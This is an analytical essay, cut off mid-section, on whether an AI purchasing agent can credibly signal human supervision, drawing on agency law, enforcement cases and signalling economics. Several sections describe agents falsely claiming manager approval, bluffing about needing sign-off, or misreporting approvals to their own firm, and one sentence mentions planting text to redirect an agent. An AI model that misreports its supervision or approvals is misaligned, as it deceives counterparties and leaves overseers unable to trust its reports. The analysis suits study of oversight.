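# Can an AI agent credibly signal how closely its principal supervises it?

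## What does it mean to say an AI agent is supervised?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions on someone's behalf. It may buy goods, make offers, move money, or write and run code. Firms have mostly used agents for internal tasks whose results an employee can check. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes agents that are beginning to deal with other organisations' agents, including some with which they have had no previous contact. Outsiders then have a reason to ask how closely a human is supervising an agent, but they often have little evidence except what the agent tells them.

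Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent is negotiating a $40,000 order with a supplier's agent and tells it, "my manager approves every order". The firm is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The supplier is the *counterparty*, which deals with the agent but cannot see the principal. The message is a *supervision claim*, a statement to a counterparty about how far a human watches, approves or can stop what the agent does.

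(The case runs slightly ahead of common practice. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly kept their outward-facing agents on narrow tasks such as answering customer queries.)

### Five statements that are easy to confuse

The manager's approval could mean at least five different things, and each would give the supplier grounds for a different conclusion.

1. *A known party stands behind the agent.* The supplier knows whom to invoice, and whom to pursue if the money never comes. It learns nothing about whether anyone at the firm is paying attention.
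2. *A human authorised this kind of action.* Perhaps the firm has given the agent standing permission to buy parts for up to 50,000 dollars. The supplier can conclude that the order falls within what the firm allows, though nobody at the firm need know that this order exists.
3. *A human approved this action.* Somebody accepted this particular order before it went through. The supplier can conclude that a person had an occasion to say no.
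4. *A human examined this action with the knowledge, time and power to refuse it.* Now the supplier can conclude rather more: the manager would probably have caught an extra zero in the quantity, or a price that the agent should never have accepted.
5. *A human can still stop or reverse this action.* Mistakes remain fixable. The supplier also learns that the deal is not final, which it may like less.

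The first two correspond to what Reid and colleagues call attribution (tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it) and authorisation (making sure each agent acts with a mandate from a principal). They treat oversight as a separate practice of keeping the agent's activity visible enough for a responsible human to interpret it and intervene. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly distinguishes who authorised an act from who can stop it.

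Examination is the most demanding of these. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identify four things a person needs to do it: causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it), self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to avert the risk. A manager who sees only the total price of an order lacks the necessary knowledge. A manager who sees everything, but whose rejection the software ignores, has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also considers whether intervening is feasible, given how often it is needed, how much effort it takes and how much harm a delay would do. For example,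 a manager can feasibly refuse one order a week, but not weigh two hundred before lunch.

The power to stop an action and the power to reverse it have different sources. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether a human must approve an action depends on how the system is designed, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action. They class payments as costly to undo. So the firm may have a good *approval gate*, a point in the agent's software that an action cannot pass until a human approves it, and still have no cheap way to get 40,000 dollars back.

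Some agents also lack a usable way to stop them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found a pause or stop mechanism for 20 of them. Four had no documented way to stop them even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only way to halt a single order is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

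In practice, then, some of the five statements can be true while others are false. A standing spending limit can authorise an order that nobody approved. A manager with a stop button may never have approved anything. A manager may also review an order carefully but be unable to reverse the payment. Read literally, "my manager approves every order" asserts only approval, though it presupposes a firm and some grant of authority. A hopeful supplier will also infer that the manager examines the orders and has a stop button, neither of which the agent has mentioned.

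### Five roles for the manager

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides a common way to describe how much supervision an agent has. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it sorts agents into five levels according to the role left for the user. In the purchasing case, the levels are:

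| User's role | What happens with the 40,000 dollar order | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The manager runs the purchase. The agent compares quotes or drafts a message on request. | Everything; the agent takes no step until the manager calls for it. |
| Collaborator | Manager and agent write a plan together and split the work. The manager might keep the price talks and leave delivery terms to the agent. | Edit the plan or the agent's work, and take over at any moment. |
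| Consultant | The agent leads the negotiation and asks for preferences: a lower price, or earlier delivery? | Comment, pause the agent, request changes. There may be no way to take over directly. |
| Approver | The agent negotiates the whole deal and turns to the manager only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches a step that requires sign-off. | Say yes or no at those points, and list in advance which actions need approval. |
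| Observer | The agent negotiates, orders and pays. | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch that shuts down everything. |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The same model with the same tools can run at any of their five levels. A supplier that recognises which company's model it is negotiating with therefore learns almost nothing about how closely the agent is supervised.

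The message "my manager approves every order" most naturally fits the approver role, but the fit is loose. Users in the first three roles can also sign off on orders, so the message rules out little except the observer role. The approver role also doesn't require approval of *every* order, since the user decides which actions need it. Feng and colleagues add that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential enough to bring to its user.

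This last difficulty matters to an outsider. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the software pauses at a fixed step regardless of what the agent has produced, from escalation, where the agent pauses when it judges that it should. If every order has a checkpoint, the manager sees the 40,000 dollar deal. With escalation, the manager sees it only if the agent has classed it as doubtful, and an agent that has badly misread the deal may be the least likely to ask.

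Even the labels are not fully standard. In Feng and colleagues' five levels, the observer's only control is an off-switch. Safin and Balta adapt the same levels, but their observer "monitors and can intervene". The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also adopts the levels, but its observer can only monitor. A supplier that heard "my manager is an observer" would need to ask which definition applied.

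### Why one level is not enough

If everyone agreed on the labels, a single level would still describe the purchasing agent badly, because its supervision varies, even within one deal.

Supervision varies by action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as a choice that an organisation makes for each class of task. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spans the levels from collaborator to approver, and four of the 30 agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically when some data changes can run in the background without it. The purchasing agent could likewise have a strict approval requirement for placing orders and none for making offers or revealing the firm's budget. The message about orders would then be true but would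 not cover most of the negotiation.

Supervision also varies in timing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its output afterwards. If an agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, "the interaction is notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it.

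Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which is whether the human can intervene before a particular output takes effect, however much time passes. If the agent holds its orders until Friday and the manager reviews them before release, the manager controls each order. If the manager instead spends Friday reading a list of orders the agent has already placed, the review can change how the agent behaves next week but can't change this week's orders. Tutors who read back through students' chats with an AI and comment on its answers, as in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), also review outputs only after they have taken effect. A spending limit set in January differs from both kinds of review because it shapes every order, even though the manager may never look at any of them.

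Baum and Laux also separate a *gate* from a *switch*. With a gate, the process cannot produce a result until the human contributes something. With a switch, the process runs by default and the human can redirect or halt it. Older scales blur this distinction. The ten-level scale of automation, which came from research on undersea teleoperation, puts "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the human has a limited time to veto", as though the second were just slightly more automatic. The difference matters to the supplier when the manager is on holiday and doesn't respond, because a gate then blocks the order while a veto window lets it go through.

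Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where a person must approve each action, is not always the stronger form of supervision. Someone who clicks "approve" on every order without judgment is a necessary part of the process but not an overseer. An attentive person with a veto may protect the firm better. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and argues that effective supervision of autonomous agents moves to the time before and after the action, because constant monitoring during it defeats the point of letting the agent act alone. If that is right, a well-run firm's honest claim may sound weak ("we set limits and review weekly"), while "my manager approves every order" sounds strong regardless of how carefully the manager checks the orders.

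Supervision also varies in the share of an agent's actions it covers. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its service. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, in part, Anthropic suggests, because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, so we can infer little about purchasing from these percentages. Anthropic also notes that an agent that looks autonomous from its side may have human review later in the process that Anthropic cannot observe. A supplier negotiating with the agent would find it even harder to tell whether a human is supervising it.

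Finally, the supervisor may not be a person. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, so "my manager" could in principle refer to another agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in new sessions of its coding agent on several plans, an automated classifier now reviews each action where the user previously had to approve it. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to asking the user, so the approver can change from software to a person in the middle of a job.

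An automated check differs from what the supplier was told, even though it may well be better than a tired manager at catching some errors. Reid and colleagues recommend applying to agents the old rule that no single actor should both initiate and approve a consequential action. They also warn that when an organisation runs many agents from one specification, the same flaw recurs in all of them. Together, these points suggest that an approving agent built to the same specification as the purchasing agent provides less separation than the two job titles imply.

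A supervision claim that covered all this would be much longer than the original. It might read: "A human purchasing manager must approve each order above 10,000 dollars before I place it, sees the full terms, and can cancel until the goods ship." The supplier could use this information, but it would still be text from an agent whose principal the supplier cannot see.

### Signatures, hashes and attestations

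Anyone who wants more than text will meet three technical tools.

A *digital signature* is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a message and anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the secret key signed exactly this message. ChatGPT Agent signs each web request it sends so that the website can confirm where the request came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among the 30 they studied that did this.

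A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. The firm could send the supplier the hash of an approval record on the day of the order and produce the record itself months later. If the supplier computes the same hash from the record, nobody has altered it since that day, although it may have been false from the start.

An *attestation* is a signed statement about a system or an event that a counterparty can check without relying on the agent's word alone. The signer might be the firm, an auditor, or a processor that reports which code it is running. Feng and colleagues, for example, propose autonomy certificates that an outside body would issue to developers. The signature protects the statement from tampering, but the counterparty still has to ask what the signer was in a position to know.

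## Who gains from misstating supervision, and in which direction?

A supplier that hears an AI agent say "my manager approves every order" should ask what the agent's firm would gain if the message were false. A firm may *overclaim*, stating more supervision than there is, or *underclaim*, stating less. The supplier has reason to worry about both, because it wants several things from the manager and some of them conflict.

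### What the supplier wants from the manager

Suppose the purchasing agent mistakes the price of a box of valves for the price of one valve and orders ten times as many as the firm needs. A manager who reads the order first would catch the mistake before the supplier buys the brass. Without that check, the supplier learns of the mistake only after machining the parts, when the firm wants to send them back.

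The supplier also wants someone to answer for the loss when a deal goes wrong. It wants to know whether the agent has the authority to agree, since bargaining with one that doesn't wastes time. And it wants the deal to be final, because a manager who can cancel until the goods ship protects the firm at the supplier's expense. The supplier would therefore prefer a manager who stays alert until the deal is agreed and can't cancel it afterwards.

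Who pays for an agent's mistake is still unsettled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that companies offering shopping agents use contract terms to disclaim responsibility for dealings between users and merchants, but that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user. It also warns that a merchant's view of the agent could support an argument that the agent was not acting for the user. It discusses one remedy, a protocol that tells the merchant the limits of the agent's authority to buy.

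### Authority without attention

Agency law determines when one party's acts bind another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the two main ways this happens. *Actual authority* is what the principal has granted, expressly or by implication. *Apparent authority* (also called ostensible authority) arises when the principal's words or conduct indicate to an outsider that the agent has authority, and the outsider reasonably relies on that. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that implied authority extends to what the agent "reasonably understands" its authority to be when it acts. The principal therefore need not have foreseen each order the agent places.

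Suppose the firm has set a limit of $50,000 and the agent agrees to a $60,000 order. The agent had no actual authority to place it. But the firm wrote to its suppliers in January that the agent "handles our purchasing", and has since paid two larger invoices without complaint. A supplier that never heard of the limit can argue that the firm's own conduct led it to think the agent could make such a deal, and it would have a good chance of getting paid.

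Without the letter and the invoices, the supplier's position is much weaker if it has only a message from the agent saying "I'm authorised up to $100,000." Apparent authority rests on what the *principal* says or does, so an agent can't ordinarily create it through its own claims. The same problem arises when an agent says "my manager approved this".

However, choosing the software and letting it write to suppliers in the firm's name is also conduct by the firm. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority already covers customer-service chatbots, so a business should bear the risk of its chatbot's promises. A customer who gets one answer from the chatbot and another from the website has no way to know which is true. The essay also argues that businesses would have less reason to keep meaningful oversight of a chatbot if they could disclaim its answers.

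Whether agency law applies to software is contested. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify problems with AI agents, such as information that the agent has and the principal lacks. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of that article, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally be agents under the common law. It cites the Restatement, the standard American summary of the subject, which holds that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent. *AI Agents are not ready* finds it unsurprising that scholars turn to agency law, which developed to govern human agents with similarly open-ended tasks and layered control, but considers the analogy harder to sustain for AI. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* sees no need to treat the AI as a legal person. That seems good enough for the supplier, since it intends to invoice the firm and the useful question is what the firm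 led the supplier to believe.

(Outsiders like the supplier get less attention from engineers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has robust ideas about making an agent do what its principal wants, but has under-theorised the third parties who deal with it.)

None of these rules depends on whether anybody was paying attention. According to the Restatement passage quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a principal's right of control presupposes the capacity to assess the agent's performance, instruct it and end the relationship. A firm whose manager never opens the activity log still has that capacity, so the supplier may be able to collect payment for an order that nobody read. The capacity may also be hard to use, since Kolt warns that monitoring might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

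### Reasons to overclaim

An agent can overstate its supervision in a single sentence, and the obvious reason to do so is to gain trust. A supplier that believes a manager reads every order may stop asking for a deposit or give the firm sixty days to pay.

An agent can also gain by falsely claiming that it must ask its principal, which is an old bargaining line. Suppose an agent is buying for a firm that would pay up to $42,000, and the supplier would accept anything above $38,000. The agent offers $39,000 and says that anything higher needs approval from the manager, who is away until Monday. If the supplier believes that the agent can't offer more, it has no reason to press. Economists have formal models of why being unable to concede can help a negotiator. The line also works after a deal. The two sides settle on $40,000, and an hour later the agent says that the manager will only approve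 $39,200. By then the supplier may have turned another buyer away.

The agent can make either move even if there is no manager. Both carry some risk for the firm, because the supplier might ask to speak to the manager or sell to another buyer who can close the deal today.

An invented approval requirement may also let the firm keep good deals and disown bad ones. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape liability typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. A supplier that has heard "my manager must approve" will find it harder to argue that it reasonably relied on a deal without that approval.

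Overclaiming supervision can also get an agent into markets that would otherwise exclude it, and silence may have the same effect as a false statement. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop for the user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifying text string that would have let Amazon spot the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging in part that Perplexity failed to disclose when the agent was shopping on a human's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

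Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 and lost it on August 4, when a federal appeals court held that Amazon's computer-hacking claims were unlikely to succeed. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, the user is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers.

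The identifying string would have shown that software was shopping, but not whether its user was watching. Still, an unlabelled agent can pass for a person at a keyboard, which implies closer supervision than most agents have. The ruling may also give developers a new reason to describe their agents as closely following users' directions, though the court's reasoning, as Cooley reports it, does not require the user to watch.

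Lighter legal duties are also a motive for overstating supervision, but only under some rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union's data-protection rule on automated decisions among the laws that a recruitment agent can trigger. The rule concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so an employer gains by saying that a recruiter makes the final choice. EU law also exempts some AI-written text from labelling if a human has reviewed it. But Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's regulatory profile depends on its field of use, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. In their scheme, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, and claiming that someone supervises it does not by itself change that.

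*An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes a scale of autonomy for AI agents, adapted from the regulation of self-driving vehicles, to help allocate liability. If courts or legislatures used such a scale to shift responsibility from users to developers as autonomy rises, both would have more reason to misstate supervision. The developer would gain by overstating how closely the user supervised the agent, and the user would gain by understating it.

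### Reasons to underclaim

Some suppliers prefer a quick, final deal to a careful one. If a rival buyer has to wait for a signature, an agent that says nobody needs to approve its order may get a few hundred dollars off the price. But if the agent's firm does require approval, the supplier may start work on an order that the manager then refuses.

Vendors have a larger reason to understate supervision, because customers and investors pay for automation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes reduced step-by-step supervision as part of the product. A company whose system still depends on people may therefore prefer not to mention them.

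Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, is a well-documented example. It told investors in five registration statements that Presto Voice, its product for taking drive-through orders, eliminated human order taking. The US securities regulator found otherwise (SEC, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). In the first version built on Presto's own technology, which the company deployed from September 2022, software transcribed the customer's speech, and workers in places such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a worker about 70% of the time.

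Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a contractor in Manila typed in full could count as having no intervention. In October 2022 one executive warned colleagues against using "automation rate with customers because it infers no supervision which isn't true". Three months later another objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

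Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted an order to cease and desist from further violations. The SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's cooperation and remedial efforts. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024.

The supplier can learn only so much from this case, for two reasons. Presto's workers were mostly doing the job themselves rather than overseeing a machine that did it. And the SEC's findings concern investors; it made no finding that drivers placing orders lost anything. The hidden workers made the service better. An executive wrote in January 2022 that with humans in the loop, "accuracy is not a major concern". A restaurant might have been glad to hear about those workers, but an investor paying for automation would not. A company can therefore have a motive to overstate human involvement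 to its restaurant customers and understate it to its shareholders at the same time.

A pending criminal case over the shopping app Nate is closer to the purchasing agent. Nate promised to complete purchases on any retail site after one tap. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors the app could transact "without human intervention" when the true automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly made the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million, and CBS News reported that the indictment describes near-total losses for investors after the company failed in 2023. Investors who tried the app would have had trouble noticing the manual work, because Saniger allegedly had staff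 put their orders first.

These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) announced a parallel civil suit, which seeks penalties and a ban on serving as a company officer or director. Both cases were in their early stages in June 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), with a status conference in the criminal case set for November 5. The firm calls it the first case over AI disclosures to head toward trial rather than settle.

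Using people behind an AI product is not itself deceptive. A lawsuit alleged that offshore workers for Innodata, a data company, were doing by hand what it presented as AI. Innodata responded that it had described itself as combining AI with human labor, and told the court that the SEC and the Justice Department had closed investigations without taking action. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the court had not ruled on Innodata's motion to dismiss as of early 2026.

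### Why an honest firm may say nothing

Given these motives, a supplier might assume a firm that won't discuss supervision is hiding something, but that would often be unfair.

If an agent announces that "nobody will look at this until Monday", a dishonest supplier knows it has until then to slip in a worse delivery term, or to plant text in a product page that redirects the agent to a different purchase. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported in November that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers to scam shops. The risk of being exploited also tempts a less scrupulous firm to exaggerate how closely it supervises its agent, much as some householders put up an alarm company's sticker without buying the alarm.

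Staffing is also private. A statement like "One manager reviews orders from nine to five, except in August" reveals the size of the purchasing team, its hours and the month when it is short-staffed. A competitor or a thief could use that information. The manager might also object, since the statement in effect publishes their work schedule.

Public documents are rarely specific about supervision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* audited 63 of them and found that 6 were clear about where checkpoints were placed, while 40 were clear about how the system used its tools. The sample deliberately favored detailed documents, so public documents in general may be less clear. However, 46 of the 63 were research papers, whose writers had no counterparty to reassure, and an undocumented checkpoint may still exist.

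A supplier learns very little when a firm says "we don't discuss our internal processes," because a dishonest firm can give the same excuse as an honest one. Saniger, for example, allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed Nate's automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret.

### When nobody at the firm lied

In all these cases people chose the misleading words, but an agent can misstate its supervision to the supplier even if nobody at the firm decided to deceive anyone.

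If a purchasing director knows that no manager reads the orders but instructs the agent to tell suppliers that one does, the director is lying through the agent. If the firm required a manager's approval until March, dropped the requirement to save time, and forgot to update the agent's instructions, the statement is out of date. The agent can also misreport an approval process that works. It might treat a standing spending limit as approval of the current order, take an unanswered request for a yes, or apply the manager's approval of $38,000 to a revised deal at $41,000. A language model can also produce "my manager has approved this" simply because such a sentence usually comes at that point in a negotiation.

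*When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that the system that took an action may also generate the explanation and the validation that justify it, which makes such errors hard to catch. If the manager learns about orders only from the agent's summaries, a false report of approval can mislead the firm as well as the supplier.

Fines and lawsuits give a director a reason not to lie. They can't deter a mistake that nobody at the firm knows about, but they can push the firm to look for it, especially where the law doesn't require proof of intent. Negligence was enough for one of the violations in Presto's case. An honest signed statement of the firm's approval policy wouldn't help much either, because it could be accurate while the agent's report about this order was false.

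A tester could measure how often an agent does this by comparing its statements to counterparties with the approval gate's own record. The enforcement cases don't provide this rate because people wrote the misleading statements in them. A supplier could not tell from the agent's error rate alone how likely a claim of approval is to be true. An agent might always report approvals correctly but also claim approval for half of the orders that never got it. If managers approve 90 of every 100 orders, the agent will claim 95 approvals, 5 of them false. If they approve only 20, it will claim 60, 40 of them false. The supplier would also need to know how often the firm approves orders, which is one of the things it was trying to learn from the agent.

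### Motives by direction

| Direction | Motive | Whom it misleads | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Trust and better terms | The supplier | The supplier, if an unchecked mistake leads to a dispute; the firm, if the law holds it to the order |
| Overclaiming | "I must ask my principal" | The supplier | The supplier, through a lower price, a delay or a deal the firm later disowns |
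| Overclaiming | Market access | The marketplace | The marketplace, which loses the chance to refuse the agent |
| Overclaiming | Lighter legal duties | Regulators and the people a decision affects | Those people, who lose protections or a human decision |
| Overclaiming | Deterring manipulation | Dishonest suppliers, and honest ones too | Any honest supplier that relies on a check nobody makes |
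| Underclaiming | Speed and finality | The supplier | The supplier, if it starts work and a manager then refuses the order |
| Underclaiming | A reputation for automation, or hiding human labor | Investors, and sometimes customers | Mainly investors, as prosecutors allege at Nate |
| Either | None: the agent misreports, or its instructions are out of date | The supplier, and perhaps the firm | The supplier or the firm, depending on what the firm's own conduct led the supplier to believe |

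## What would make a supervision claim believable in theory?

An agent can easily say "My manager approves every order" when it isn't true, and a firm can have several reasons to want it to. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and sellers of goods rather than software agents. Their models identify the conditions under which a supplier would be right to believe such a statement, but can't be used to determine whether a particular agent's statement is true.

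### When words alone are enough

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. In the standard model, which Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests overlap, the message can still convey roughly what the sender knows. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

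Suppose the manager reads some share of the agent's orders, and the supplier considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The supplier wants to ship a matching share of the goods on credit, so 60% if the manager reads 60% of the orders. The manager's firm always wants ten percentage points more. The supplier can't trust an exact report, because a firm at 60% would report 70%, but it can trust a choice between two vague messages. Firms below 30% say "we read few of them" and get 15% of the goods on credit, and firms above 30% say "we read many of them" and get 65%. A firm at exactly 30% wants 40%, which is equally far from both offers, so it has no reason to prefer either message. This assumes that each side dislikes too much credit as much as too little. If the firm wanted 25 or more extra points, the supplier couldn't trust the vague messages either.

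Most buyers want more than ten extra points and would take all the credit on offer, however little the manager reads, so they would all send whichever message earns the most credit. If six firms in ten supervise their agents, a supplier that hears the claim should still put the chance that this buyer supervises its agent at six in ten.

A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes two extreme cases. If sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver can learn nothing from the messages. A purchase has elements of both, so a supplier can reasonably believe some of an agent's messages and ignore others. It should give little weight to "my manager won't go above $39,000", since the two sides are dividing a fixed sum. But it can usually believe "nobody here has checked the quantity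 yet, so please query it if it looks odd", since a firm that had checked would have little reason to say it hadn't.

### A signal that costs the unsupervised more

A firm that can't persuade the supplier with words could do something expensive instead, but the expense has to be greater for firms whose claims are false. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. In the paper's example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Anyone can buy education, which doesn't affect productivity. An amount *y* of education costs an applicant in the less productive group *y* and one in the more productive group *y*/2.

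Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant nets 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, so skips it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − *y\**/2 with the education, so gets it if *y\** is below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

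Many obvious ways to demonstrate supervision fail because they are no harder for an unsupervised firm than for a supervised one. A $500 fee for a "human-supervised" badge costs every firm the same. A twenty-minute pause before each acceptance is worse, because a supervised firm has to interrupt a manager while an unsupervised one needs only a timer. An offer to put the purchasing manager on the phone within five minutes is better, because a firm whose manager is already reading the orders loses only a few minutes, while a firm without such a person has to hire or impersonate one. However, convincing synthetic voices are making impersonation cheaper.

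Spence adds that the same characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability and not another. The phone call distinguishes firms with a reachable manager from firms without one, but it is much less useful for telling whether the manager studied the order beforehand or opened it only when the phone rang.

Spence calls an observable trait a *signal* if a person can alter it and an *index* if they can't. A software agent has few useful indices, because its owner can change its name, model, speed and writing style. The owner's history is harder to change, but it is weak evidence of who reads the agent's orders on a given day.

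Costly signals matter most where reputation is weak. Spence modelled job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to gain from a reputation for honesty. A firm that buys valves from the same supplier every month has a reputation to lose, but an agent acting for a new buyer on a marketplace is more like Spence's applicants.

Signals can also separate the groups and leave everyone worse off. If the two groups of applicants are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer pays each person the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1 and the more productive net 2 − *y\**/2, which is below 1.5 for every bar that separates them. Similarly, if suppliers insisted on a live call for every order, well-run firms could lose more in managers' time than they gained in better terms.

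### Reading silence

Now suppose the firm has evidence that the supplier can easily check, such as an approval log held by a trusted third party. The firm can withhold the log but can't falsify it. Two papers from 1981 conclude that in such cases the firm will reveal everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the logic with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. A buyer who is told "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme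 skepticism".

Among firms that use purchasing agents, those whose managers read 90% of orders would show their logs. Firms at 80% would then be the best of those staying silent, and they would show their logs to avoid being taken for worse ones. This would continue down the scale until only firms with no supervision to show stayed silent, so others could infer that a firm that says "we don't discuss our internal processes" doesn't supervise its agent.

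The argument works only for statements that somebody can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "My manager supervises me closely" resembles the doctor's claim. "A named employee approved this order at 10:42, before it went out" is closer to the diamond's weight, although whether the employee was paying attention is as hard to verify as the doctor's claim.

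The supplier also has limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a firm might tell the supplier about its approval gate and the manager's job title, but not that the manager approves two hundred orders a day. The model's buyer protects itself by assuming that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one.

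Milgrom's main result also assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied why company managers withhold information from shareholders even when releasing it would not hurt future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders can't tell whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news.

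Suppose only half of all firms keep approval records they could show, and that whether a firm keeps records is unrelated to how closely it supervises. As before, the manager could be reading any share of the orders. The supplier can't tell a firm without records from one hiding records that show little supervision. In equilibrium, firms with records show them only if the manager reads more than about 41% of orders. That is also the share the supplier should expect the manager to read at a firm that shows nothing. If nine firms in ten kept records, the figure would fall to about 24%. It reaches zero, as in the apple example, only when every firm keeps records.

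The supplier should ask whether the firm would have evidence if its claim were true. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. If the supplier knows that the firm's platform logs every approval by default, a refusal to share the log suggests weak supervision. If the firm built the agent itself, it may refuse only because it has no log. These models leave out honest reasons for silence, such as protecting staff or keeping a dishonest supplier from learning when nobody is watching.

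Grossman also suggests guarantees as a substitute for evidence that nobody can check. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car was built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee against breakdowns. The purchasing firm could similarly promise in writing to pay for whatever its agent orders, mistakes included. That promise costs a firm much less if it catches its agent's mistakes. A supplier worried mainly about getting paid may value the promise more than proof that a manager was watching.

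However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. In purchasing, the chance of a loss also depends on the supplier, who has little reason to query an order for ten times too many valves if the promise makes the firm pay for them all. If the supplier shared the loss, it would still have some reason to query the order.

### How large must the penalty be?

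Most supervision claims fall between cheap talk, where a firm can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where it can't lie at all. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this middle case, in which a firm can lie but at a cost, such as a fine.

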